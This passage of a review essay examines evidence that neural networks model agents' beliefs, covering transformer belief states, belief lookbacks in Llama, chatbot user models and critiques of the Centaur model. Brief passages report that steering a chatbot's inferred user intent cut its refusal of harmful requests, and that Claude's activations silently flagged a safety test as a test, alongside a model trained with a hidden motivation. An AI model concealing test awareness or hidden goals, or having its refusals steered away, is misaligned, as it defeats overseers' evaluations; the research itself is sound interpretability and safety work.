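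Tauzin objects that the bonobos had learned in earlier trials that a person who saw the food would hand it over without pointing from them. When the person hadn't seen it, an ape that didn't point got food only a third of the time. Pointing more when a screen was in the way could therefore be a response to rewards. Tauzin and colleagues ran a study that gave apes no such practice. The apes could adjust their pointing, but unlike human infants, they didn't use it to give an ignorant or mistaken partner more relevant information.

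### What choices can decide

An experiment can refute a stated behaviour rule but not every possible rule, because a table of the right answers, like the list of conversations in Block's machine, could pass any finite set of tests. A claim that an ape or a network attributes beliefs is therefore clearest when it specifies which rule the ape or network outperformed. For example, other researchers can check whether it does better than a predictor that goes by where the person last looked.

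If the behaviour rule and the belief model predict the same choices, those choices don't favour either one. Sceptics sometimes treat the rule as the simpler explanation. That is plausible when the rule is "she goes where she last saw it", but much less so once it needs clauses for notes, languages, unreliable colleagues and see-through barriers.

We can also be biased towards the belief model. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk point out that people readily take certain behaviour as evidence of a theory of mind, which makes it easy to assume from the start that chimpanzees have one. We can easily assume the same of a language model that writes fluently about what Sam thinks, but the model would learn to write that way from its training text whether or not it had a theory of mind.

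The most informative behavioural experiments test whether learning transfers. Researchers could invent a cue absent from the training text, such as a coloured tag that tells office workers which fridge their lunch is in. They would train a predictor on records of which fridge people open after seeing the tag, then test it on what those people tell a friend, or what they do after someone swaps the tags. Success would be hard to explain with separate rules for each action. An AI system that acts on a computer could also take something close to the goggles test. It would discover for itself that files with an arbitrary mark appear blank from certain accounts, then predict what another user of such an account will do.

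Success with new cues may be enough for a shopkeeper who only wants accurate predictions, because it shows that the predictions hold when conditions change. But it is still indirect evidence about the computation. The middle variable might represent what someone has had access to rather than what they believe, and the two could give the same answers in every test so far. To distinguish them in an ape, researchers have to devise another test, but in a network they can also record the activations, look for the variable and change it.

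## What has been found inside networks that predict agents

Such a variable is easiest to look for in a network trained on artificial agents. Researchers who build the agents know the value of every hidden variable at every step, which nobody knows for a person.

### Belief states

Suppose Ana's lunches follow a three-day cycle: soup on the first day, pie on the second, and on the third whichever of the two a coin toss picks. An observer who knows the cycle, but not which day of it comes next, can narrow this down from her orders. The days of the cycle are *hidden states*. The observer's probabilities for them make up a *belief state*, which starts at one third each and changes with every order by Bayes' rule:

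new P(s′) = Σ P(s) × P(order, s′ | s) / P(order).

The sum runs over the states s that Ana could have been in, and s′ is the state she moves to.

| Orders seen so far | Tomorrow's place in the cycle | Soup tomorrow | Soup the day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any of the three | 50% | 50% |
| Soup, then pie | The coin toss | 50% | 100% |
| Pie, then soup | The soup day or the pie day | 50% | 25% |

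The three belief states give the same prediction for tomorrow but different ones for the day after. A network that only has to predict the next order could therefore not represent the difference today and compute it from the full record a day later.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers form belief states when they learn only to predict the next symbol. The first source had three hidden states and three symbols, so a belief state consisted of three probabilities, one for each hidden state. Because these add up to 1, each belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and for this source the points form a fractal. A linear probe on the trained network's 64 final-layer activations reproduced the fractal, even when the team fitted the probe to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When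 they shuffled the belief states so that they no longer matched the right sequences, the probe put every point in the middle of the triangle.

Their second source emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, as in Ana's cycle, but the network represented them differently. The distances between its representations matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). This pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers, presumably because the last layer can discard information that the next prediction doesn't need. Training that rewards only the immediate output can therefore still produce a representation of information that matters later.

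Other researchers have found the same patterns in different types of network. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports nearly identical patterns in four network designs, and none in networks with random weights. But in some tests in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), which used sources with four hidden states, a probe did as well on the activations of an untrained transformer as on those of a trained one. An untrained network still passes its input along in scrambled form, and a probe can recover the hidden state from this if the state depends mostly on the last few symbols.

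The term "belief state" refers to an observer's uncertainty about the source, for example about which day of the cycle Ana is on. It doesn't refer to anything Ana believes, so finding belief states in a network is not the same as finding an agent model.

### Why an agent description is always available

Ana's cycle does not depend on what anyone else does. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that respond to each other. These agents are *transducers*, small machines that receive a symbol, then emit a symbol and update a memory with fixed probabilities. In a pair, each agent receives the symbols the other emits.

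They first proved that any joint process can be presented as two such agents in a feedback loop. Take any two sequences, x and y, that unfold together. The probability of each new pair of symbols, given the past, always splits into two factors:

P(xₜ, yₜ | past) = P(yₜ | past) × P(xₜ | yₜ, past).

We can group the factors for y into one "agent" and the factors for x into another. Each "agent" responds only to what has already happened, which is all the loop requires.

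An agent description can be fitted to daily rainfall and umbrella sales. One agent buys umbrellas in response to the weather, and the other is the weather, which formally receives the sales figures as input but need not depend on them. Nobody would conclude from this that rain has a mind, so the fit of an agent description is not evidence that agents produced the data or that a network trained on the data represents agents. Ehrlich and colleagues treat the description's usefulness as a matter of degree that depends on how complex each agent has to be.

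They measure the benefit by how many numbers an observer has to track. If both agents have three memory states, and one agent has already chosen one of three actions but the observer hasn't yet seen which, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Their probabilities add up to 1, so a belief state for the whole system has 26 free numbers.

An observer who tracks the agents separately needs three probabilities for the first agent's memory and nine for the second agent's memory and action. Each set must sum to 1, so only 2 + 8 = 10 of these numbers are free. The observer multiplies to get the probability of any combination. If the first agent is in some state with probability 0.6 and the second is in some state with probability 0.5, the chance of both is 0.3. Multiplying is valid only if knowing one agent's state wouldn't help the observer guess the other's. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that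 if this condition holds at the start, it continues to hold as long as the observer sees every symbol that passes between the agents.

Tracking agents separately takes fewer numbers than tracking them jointly, and the difference grows quickly with the number of agents. When five agents pass symbols around in a circle, as in the children's game of telephone, separate tracking takes 40 numbers and joint tracking takes 59,048.

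### Separate records for separate agents

To test whether networks use this, Ehrlich and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from a pair of agents, one with three memory states and one with two. The networks received only the symbols. By the end of training, linear probes recovered the correct belief state for each agent with an R² of at least 0.992.

That figure should be compared with the probes' score before any training, which was already at least 0.83 when the team swapped the two agents' roles. The sequences are only eight symbols long, so even scrambled activations preserve much of the information a probe needs. Training still cut the unexplained share of the variation by a factor of 40 to 280 across the two arrangements.

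The edits are stronger evidence. Ehrlich and colleagues took the belief state for one agent from a different sequence and wrote it into the activations, leaving the other agent's alone. Because they had built the agents, they could calculate exactly what a perfect observer with that mixture of beliefs would predict. They measured success by

gap closed = 1 − D(edited, target) / D(unedited, target),

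where D is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The edits closed about 98% of the gap.

They also tried partial edits, which moved the belief state only part of the way towards the new one. In general, no sequence of symbols would lead an observer to these in-between beliefs, so the network can't have stored the right predictions for them. Its output still followed the perfect observer's, which is hard to reconcile with a table of remembered cases. Halfway between the old and new belief states, the output was at least 16 times closer to the correct in-between prediction than to the prediction for either state.

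Reading a variable and changing it required different directions in the activations. Ehrlich and colleagues report that running a probe in reverse sometimes failed, apparently because the probe had found a faint copy of the belief state that had little effect on the output. They had to fit a separate map from belief states to activations. A probe can therefore score perfectly by reading a copy that the network barely uses.

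The edits also failed for some agents. When one of the pair was a different type of two-state machine, the edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three cases out of four. In the fourth, the edit moved the output away from the target, widening the gap by 41%. An edit designed not to disturb the other agent's record closed only 14% of the gap, and Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why.

A more serious problem for predicting people is that the data may omit part of the exchange. Suppose an observer sees what Ana orders but not the messages her colleague sends her. An unusual order could mean either that her own state has changed or that he has written something persuasive, so the observer has to infer the two together, as with beliefs and desires. In one artificial example, hiding either agent's symbols raised the number of dimensions that a perfect observer needs from 8 to about 22.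 The number in trained networks also rose, from 16 on average to 27 or 28, with an increase in all ten comparisons. Data on human choices usually omit most of what people hear from each other, so a network trained on them may have little to gain from a separate record for each person.

The agents in these experiments are also very simple. A transducer has a memory state, but no goal and no beliefs that could be false. The networks had internal models of each agent's state, and these models causally affected the networks' predictions. But they were not agent models, because they had no separate variables for what an agent believes and what it wants.

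### Two drinks and three lookbacks

In an early study, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu and colleagues looked for representations of story characters' beliefs in two 7-billion-parameter language models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, linear probes could separately read the protagonist's belief and the true situation, as an all-knowing reader would see it. Editing these representations changed the models' performance on false-belief questions. Later work found that irrelevant changes to the prompt shifted the representation of the character's belief, while the representation of the true situation was fairly stable.

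Probes of this kind can locate information about a belief without showing how the model arrived at it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole path from story to answer, mainly in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is then asked, for example, what Carla believes the cup contains.

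The path depends on *attention*, the operation by which a transformer compares one position in a text with earlier positions and copies information from those that match. It has four steps:

1. The model labels Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first character, the first object and the first drink, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second of each. Prakash and colleagues call these labels *ordering IDs*.
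2. At the word "coffee", it stores the IDs of Carla and the cup next to the ID of the coffee. At "beer", it does the same with Bob and the bottle.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their IDs travel to the end of the prompt. Attention looks back for the place where the same two IDs are stored, and retrieves the ID "second drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
4. Attention then looks back for the second drink and retrieves the word itself, "coffee". This is the *answer lookback*.

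A single edit gives evidence for the last two steps. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues ran the model on both stories and copied its activations at the end of the prompt from the second run into the first. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the word had already arrived. But when they copied them anywhere between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer".

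Beer is the wrong answer to both questions. It is the first drink in the original story, so the answer makes sense only if the activations at that stage contained "first drink" and not yet the word "tea". The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories. In another experiment, the team swapped what the model had stored at the two drinks. Between layers 33 and 38, this made the model answer with the other drink.

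In this version of the story, neither character knows what the other did, so the correct answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues then added two sentences saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions and that Carla can't observe Bob's, so Bob now knows about the coffee.

To handle this, the model uses a *visibility lookback*. It forms another ID at the sentence about who can see whom. When it processes the question, it uses a copy of that ID to look back and fetch information about the person Bob can see. The team tested this by copying in activations from a story where one character could see the other, to find out when the answer would change from "unknown" to the drink:

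| What the team replaced | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Activations at the visibility sentence | 10 to 23 |
| Activations at the question and answer | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, the two edits worked only when made together. A lookback would produce this result, because the two copies of the ID have to match before the model can fetch anything. The evidence is consistent with the model fetching the observed character's ID, but the stories had only two characters, too few to confirm this.

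### Belief tracking or bookkeeping

Prakash and colleagues asked whether language models track beliefs systematically or rely on superficial associations, and they conclude that the evidence for a systematic solution is strong. That seems right for these stories. The IDs work the same way whichever names, containers and drinks a story uses, and associations between particular words would not explain why the model answers "beer" after the edit.

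A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that it has much to do with belief. Earlier researchers found ordering IDs in models that read plain statements such as "Box Z contains coffee". Storing who goes with which container and which drink helps a model answer almost any question about a text. The first two lookbacks would work just as well for answering what Carla put in the cup, which is not a question about belief.

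The sceptic could add that we would expect a pattern matcher, in the exact sense, to have such IDs. "Bob" in one story and "Maria" in another share an ID, the same internal code, if each is the first character in their story. The networks that Chang, Park and colleagues trained on random tables made substitutions in much the same way, by giving interchangeable fragments one code.

Any system that tracks beliefs has to do some bookkeeping, so the two don't exclude each other. A record represents someone's belief if it is tied to that person, changes with what they have access to, and combines with their desires to produce an action. Llama's records are tied to particular characters, and with the visibility lookback, what the model retrieves for Bob also depends on what Bob could see. The model therefore does part of what belief tracking requires.

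The evidence does not show whether the model combines beliefs and desires to predict action. The questions are about what Bob believes, not what he will do, and language models have answered questions about belief correctly while failing questions about action. The stories also don't give the characters any desires. A further experiment could state that Bob is looking for coffee, edit the visibility ID, and check whether the model's prediction of where he looks changes. It could also check whether the prediction stays the same if he wants beer instead.

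The instructions also supply much of the solution. They state that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action, and that the answer should otherwise be "unknown". That is close to rule (d), which predicts that Ana goes where she last saw her lunch, so the model has to apply the rule but doesn't have to come up with it. The text also states who can see whom, whereas in Ullman's altered stories a model had to infer that people can see through a transparent bag. It would be useful to test whether the word "transparent" produces the same visibility ID as an explicit statement.

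Each container in the example receives only one drink, so a character can lack a belief but never hold a false one. A stricter test would avoid questions whose answers match the real situation. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) applies such a standard to questions about what one character thinks another thinks. It classes a question as solvable by a shortcut if the correct answer matches either the real situation or the answer to a simpler question about one character's own belief. The paper also hides one paragraph at a time from the model's attention to test whether the answer depends on the paragraph it should.

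There is some evidence of mechanisms more specific to belief. *Mechanist* (2026) tested the Pythia models, a family of small open language models, on questions that required distinguishing facts about the world from personal beliefs and from beliefs attributed to someone else. It identified separate "belief heads", components of the attention operation whose removal affected the belief questions. During training, changes in these abilities followed changes in the effect of removing the corresponding heads. If this holds up, the models use more than a general index of who did what. But a model can recognize that a sentence attributes a belief to James without having to predict what James will do.

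### What a user's words give away

A chatbot's user is a real person, so a representation of the user might seem closer to a model of human action than a representation of Bob is. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 chatbot. They took the results as evidence that the chatbot builds an internal model of its user. Their *reading* probes used the activations after a prompt that asked about the user, while their *control* probes used the activations at the end of the user's message. The team also used the control probes to steer the chatbot.

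Garg calculated the surface baseline for the same conversations, using only counts of words and short letter sequences:

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the baseline, and every control probe scores slightly below it. The baseline still reaches 0.91 to 0.98 when it uses only the user's side of the conversation.

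The reason is that Chen and colleagues generated the conversations with two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, instead of collecting them from real users. The models played users with an assigned age, gender and so on, and wrote text to match. When Garg trained the baseline on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's, its accuracy fell to 0.76 for gender, 0.88 for age and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Some of what the baseline had learned was evidently GPT-3.5's style of playing users.

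The comparison removes the evidence that the probe scores seemed to provide, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has no model of its user. If someone's words make their age obvious, a chatbot with an excellent model of the user and a probe that merely picks up vocabulary will both get the age right, just as the habit predictor and the belief model both predict Ana correctly on an ordinary day. With a baseline of 0.97, even an excellent model could raise the score only slightly.

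A better test would separate the user from the wording. A father might paste in a message from his teenage daughter and ask how to reply. Most of the words are a teenager's, but the user is a middle-aged man. If a probe trained on ordinary conversations predicted the father's age from the activations while a word-count baseline predicted the daughter's, word counts could not explain the probe's result.

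### Does steering answer the objection?

Another approach is to change the supposed user model while keeping the wording the same, and see what happens. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They argue that researchers should look for the chatbot's assumptions about the user, which may be wrong, so they used the chatbot's own answers to multiple-choice questions as the correct values. The questions covered 13 attributes, including gender, income and whether the user's intent was benign.

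The method uses two copies of the same model. The first reads a conversation. A trained *read map* compresses its activations at one layer, 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama 3.1, into 128. The second copy sees only a question about the user, without the conversation. A trained *write map*, B, adds the 128 numbers, v, to its activations h:

h′ = h + Bv.

Training adjusts the two maps until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. The second copy has no other access to the conversation, so all the information it needs about the user must pass through those 128 numbers. The team used about 58,000 conversations and prompts, nearly half of them real conversations between people and chatbots.

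To steer the model, they took the average difference in v between two groups of users, such as those it classed as male and those it classed as female, and added that difference through B. In Llama 3.1, this changed the answer about the user to the intended one 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering the original activations directly and 13% for a random change of the same size. The advantage over direct steering was smaller in two other models, at 23 and 13 percentage points.

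These edits answer part of the objection. Letter and word counts can explain why a probe finds the user's gender in the activations, but not why changing the activations changes what the model does. The model therefore uses a state that carries information about the user.

The 78% is weaker evidence than it looks because the training selected B for its ability to change answers to these same questions. The edit may partly just push the model towards the option "female". It also wasn't very precise, since the answers about the other 12 attributes changed 37% of the time.

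Effects on behaviour outside the training are more convincing. Holmov and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 a set of harmful requests, which it refused 98% of the time. When they shifted the user's inferred intent from adversarial towards benign, the refusal rate for the same requests fell to 62%. Random changes and changes to the user's inferred gender had much weaker effects.

It is less clear that the edited state represents the user's intent. The direction from adversarial to benign was nearly the same as the directions from hostile to conversational, from sceptical of AI to trusting, and from low to high tolerance for errors. A single variable for whether the exchange is friendly would give that result. More than half of the training material consisted of prompts written to get harmful answers, in which bad intent and harmful requests go together, so the edit may have made the request, rather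 than the user, look more innocent. To separate the two, researchers would need cases where a well-meaning person makes an alarming request, such as a nurse asking about fatal doses, and where a malicious person makes a harmless one.

Steering also leaves Garg's original question open, because a network can use an internal model that holds only what a simple function of the text would give. Holmov and colleagues compared their probes with random vectors and with the full activations, but not with a classifier that sees only the words. If such a classifier matched the chatbot's answers about its users equally well, the 128 numbers could be a summary of vocabulary and tone that influences the replies.

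The same team also trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 there. Results from role-played users, such as those in the 2024 study, may therefore be weak evidence of what a chatbot represents in ordinary use, whatever baseline they are compared with.

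Even a convincing user model would only be a step towards a model of human action. Age and income are traits, which can be used in a behaviour rule such as "people over sixty buy this". The inferred intent is nearer to a desire, but the experiments measured how it affected the chatbot's own replies, not whether the chatbot could use it to predict what the user would do next.

### Reading activations as text

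All these methods are limited because a probe can find only the variable researchers train it to find, so someone has to think of "first drink" or "benign intent" before looking. Researchers' first guess about how the Othello network coded the discs was wrong.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for describing a language model's activations in text without a list of variables chosen in advance. It uses three copies of the model, the first of which is the one under study. Researchers train the second to turn one of the first copy's activations into a passage, and the third to reconstruct the activation from that passage. They score the pair by how closely the reconstruction matches the original. A passage that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative text.

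While Anthropic's model Claude was completing a rhyming couplet, the text produced from its activations mentioned the rhyme word "rabbit" before Claude had written it. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the texts referred to the situation as a test 16% of the time, though Claude never mentioned this in its output. The rate in real conversations was below 1%. Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motivation and asked other systems to discover it. They succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the method and in less than 3% without it.

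The texts can be wrong, though. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation. That error is easy to catch, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning would be much harder to spot. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it translates.

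Suppose the method were applied to a predictor of human action and produced the sentence "Ana thinks her lunch is in the blue fridge". This would be a good reason to look for a variable that tracks her belief. But a language model does the translating, and people routinely use "thinks" to describe someone who hasn't seen an object move, so the sentence might well be the same if the activation recorded only where Ana last saw her lunch. To tell whether the predictor used a belief or a behaviour rule, researchers would still have to edit the activation in cases where the two would lead to different predictions.

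None of these methods fully explains how a network works. Researchers can still show that a network has a variable for what Bob knows by finding one and changing it, even if the rest of the network remains unexplained. Showing that a network has no model of the person it predicts is harder, because they would have to rule out every form that such a model could take.

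## Models trained on millions of human choices

Researchers have judged models of human choices mostly by how well they predict those choices. Centaur, which Binz and colleagues trained on 10.7 million choices, predicts people well, but its critics say it does so for the wrong reasons.

### What Centaur predicts

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with Llama, the language model they had built it from, and with 14 hand-written models from psychology and statistics. The average errors per choice were:

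| Test | Centaur | Llama | Hand-written model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story (magic carpets) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New structure (three options) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

The hand-written model performed poorly with the third option, given that random guessing among three options produces an error of 1.10. Centaur also performed poorly on logical reasoning, where it typically assigned a probability of only 0.19 to the answer a person chose, compared with 0.15 for Llama.

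The three-option task was more familiar than it sounds, because the training data included gambling tasks with more than three options, but none with exactly three. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six other new experiments, including ones on moral decisions and economic games. Centaur clearly beat Llama in five of them. In the sixth, which involved a long sequence of decisions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

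They also ran Centaur through experiments on its own, feeding its choices back into the input. One was the two-step task, in which a player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. There the player picks an alien, who may give them treasure. Suppose a ship that usually goes to the blue planet goes to the red one, and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats rewarded choices will take the same ship again, while one who plans will take the other ship, because it usually goes to red. Some people repeat, some plan, and some do a mixture of both, and Centaur's simulated players varied in the same way.

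Centaur's reproduction of the variation among players is better evidence than a low average error, because a model that imitated only the average player would have missed that variation. But the rule "switch ships after a reward on an unusual flight" produces the same choices as planning, so the result doesn't show that Centaur plans.

In another test, Centaur simulated a person predicting other players' choices in four economic games. It was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% of the time about artificial players with matched statistics. Binz and colleagues count the 35% in Centaur's favour, because people had also struggled to predict the artificial players. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported the 64% as Centaur's accuracy across a series of experiments, but it comes from this test.

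*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur could model any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them. Such a network may be able to do that with different training, but Centaur as trained predicted human players much better than artificial ones. It may have learned something specific to people, or the artificial players may just have been harder for anyone to predict.

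### What earlier choices reveal

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependencies between successive choices. Centaur still beat the hand-written models when its input contained no task, and it underperformed in other tasks when they removed the choice history.

A result from Binz and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In two experiments, one on risky choices and one on choosing between earlier and later rewards, Centaur did only as well as the hand-written models when it predicted each choice independently of the others.

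A person's earlier choices help predict later ones partly because people differ. Binz and colleagues gave each hand-written model a single set of parameters for everyone. Suppose half the people in a gambling experiment take the risky option 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A model with one setting for everyone predicts 50% and has an error of 0.693. A model that uses each person's first few choices to identify which group they belong to gets close to 0.500. That gap of 0.19 is larger than Centaur's average advantage of 0.13 over the hand-written models. Adapting to individuals could therefore account for the whole advantage, although some of the hand-written models also respond to a person's earlier choices and rewards.

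Adapting to individuals is hardly a shortcut, since inverse planning also infers from someone's past choices how much they like risk. A predictor that has learned only that people tend to repeat their choices doesn't make this sort of inference. Suppose a player has pressed B eight times because slot machine B pays well, and then B pays nothing three times in a row. A predictor that only counts presses will give B a higher probability than before, while one that also uses the payouts will predict a switch. If the machines' payouts never change, both can have a low error. We therefore need to know whether Centaur also uses the payouts, and its reliance on choice history doesn't show this.

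### An instruction to press J

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed the input in three ways. In one version, they removed the instructions but kept the description of each round. In another, they kept only the choices. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J when the marker before a choice appeared.

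Liu and Ding measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, not how many answers it got right. Live Science nevertheless reported that Centaur continued to choose the correct answers, and described the instruction as "Please choose option A".

When the instructions were missing or misleading, Centaur still predicted better than the hand-written models in all four tasks, and better than Llama in two. When given only the choices, it beat the hand-written models in two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

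The results don't support such a strong conclusion, because the version without instructions still contains a lot of information. In one task, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens, and the text for each round describes the tree, the garden, the choice and the points. A careful reader could work out the aim of the game from a few rounds. Liu and Ding added the instruction to press J to deal with this problem.

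But that order tests whether Centaur follows instructions, and Centaur is designed to predict what people do. The people in the data received the original instructions and never saw the order, so the altered text seems to describe someone who is told to press J and keeps pressing other buttons. Suppose a reader starts out 95% sure that this person will obey, and expects an obedient person to press another button 1% of the time and a disobedient one 50% of the time. After one press of another button, the probability that the person is obeying falls to 28%, and after two it is below 1%. By then, even a predictor that understood the order perfectly would have good reason to expect the person not to follow it.

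The first choice is more informative because the text does not yet include any of the person's choices. If Centaur understood the instruction, it should predict J there. That one prediction would barely affect an average over a long session.

In all four tasks, Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was making some use of what Liu and Ding removed. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had done enough to shift the burden of proof but had not refuted the broader programme.

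The tests with a new story, structure or domain, which Liu and Ding did not address, are evidence against the idea that Centaur merely memorised its training experiments. They are weaker evidence against Xie and Zhu's explanation, because a general tendency such as repeating the last choice could carry over from one experiment to another.

### Which parts of the text matter

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, carried out a broader version of these tests. They trained 14 language models on Centaur's data, the largest with 14 billion parameters, a fifth as many as Centaur. They then altered the text for eight of the models in 27 experiments, and calculated

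share retained = (error of guessing − error with altered text) / (error of guessing − error with full text).

A value of 1 means that the model lost nothing, and 0 means that it did no better than guessing.

| What the model received | Share retained |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with vague phrases such as "some points" in place of details | −0.12 |
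| Minimal instructions and the choices alone | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions took away little of the models' predictive power, as Liu and Ding had found with Centaur, but removing the details of what people saw and what results they got took away almost all of it. The models were evidently doing more than continuing a sequence of button presses.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier rounds. This hardly changed the models' predictions in a task where people picked the odd one out of three objects and each set of objects was independent of the last. It did change the predictions in a task where each offer depended on the person's previous answer, so the models had apparently learned when order matters.

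The negative values may reflect more than missing information, because a predictor can always match guessing by giving every option the same probability. The models had trained on full text and had never seen a session in which every payout was "some points", so the unfamiliar wording may have confused them. The test shows what these models rely on, but a network trained on choices alone might do much better than −0.26. Choice history was also enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, as accepted by Oh and Gobet, who ran their alterations on the small models, not on Centaur.

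They also compared models of different sizes. With enough trainable parameters added, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new people in familiar experiments as well as Oh and Gobet's 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur. The eight main models all had errors between 0.51 and 0.54 in this test. These figures average over experiments, so they aren't comparable with Centaur's 0.44. On 18 new experiments, the same models had errors from 0.79 to 1.03, and the larger ones did clearly better.

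On the familiar experiments, all 14 models beat the best language model without this training, but only three beat it on the new ones. For most of them, training on millions of human choices was less useful in a new experiment than what a larger language model had already learned from text. A small model's success with new people is therefore little evidence of how it will do when the experiment changes.

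### Same choices, different workings

Even if a model matched people's choices in every experiment, it might not work as people do, because many different mechanisms could produce the same choices. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against an *ascription fallacy*, which is concluding that a system works as people do because its output is the same. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to match people's choices, so we should expect a match if the training worked.

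Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's activations predicted the activity in people's brain scans better than Llama's did. Critics argue that a network and a brain may both respond to the same features of a task without processing them in the same way.

This reasoning is sound, and Block's conversation machine is an extreme example of it. But it limits all inferences from behaviour, including the inference that Centaur does *not* work as people do. Da Pelo and colleagues therefore also compared Centaur's design with four things that psychologists say people do in the two-step task: learn from each result, plan using knowledge of where the ships go, remember earlier events, and forget most of them because memory is limited. They credited Centaur only with remembering, which gave it a weighted score of 0.17 out of 1.

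Two of the verdicts are doubtful. Centaur failed on learning because its parameters don't change during a session. But its activations do, and the networks trained on hidden cycles used theirs to keep a running estimate while their parameters stayed fixed. Centaur failed on planning because it has no explicit component for the ships' routes. The Othello network had no explicit component for the board either, but researchers found a board in its activations. Da Pelo and colleagues didn't look for the routes in Centaur's activations, so their score is based on how Binz and colleagues built Centaur, without testing what it learned to compute. The verdict on limited memory is better supported, because Centaur can consult the whole text of a session, while people can keep only three or four items in mind.

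Da Pelo and colleagues also argue that Centaur's results are easy to match. They gave five general-purpose language models, with no training on human choices, a file about the two-step task. The best had an error of 0.54, against Centaur's 0.51. But the file listed which aliens would hand over treasure in the current round, something no player could know. When they withheld this information, the errors of two models rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 that guessing gives. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that an ordinary language model can do what Centaur does.

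### Prediction without explanation

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has been one of Centaur's most persistent critics. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) object that nobody has subjected Centaur to *severe tests*, meaning tests that a claim would probably fail if it were false. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes an earlier article in which Bowers and colleagues demanded severe tests of networks that recognise images.

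A model can have a low average error without capturing the effect an experiment was designed to reveal. The habit predictor had a low average error on Ana's fridges but was wrong every time her lunch moved in front of her. Centaur's simulated experiments were a more demanding test, but Binz and colleagues ran them for only three kinds of task.

Bowers and colleagues also argue that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves implausibly when given simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, their tests found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. This matters for prediction as well as theory, because a network trained only on people's results in memory tests of ordinary difficulty has little basis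 for predicting their results in a much harder one. A model with a limited memory built in would at least predict that people fail.

People tend to take longer over a choice when they are more uncertain, and Binz and colleagues reported that the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in reaction times, against 77% for the hand-written models. Da Pelo and colleagues seem right to reply that this uncertainty is calculated from the choice probabilities, so the result adds no independent evidence about how Centaur works.

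Bowers and colleagues' last objection is that successful prediction doesn't imply successful explanation. Prediction is still useful. Musslick (2025) compares a reliable simulator of experimental participants to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and has sped up research in chemistry. But a list of accurate probabilities doesn't explain to a psychologist why people choose as they do.

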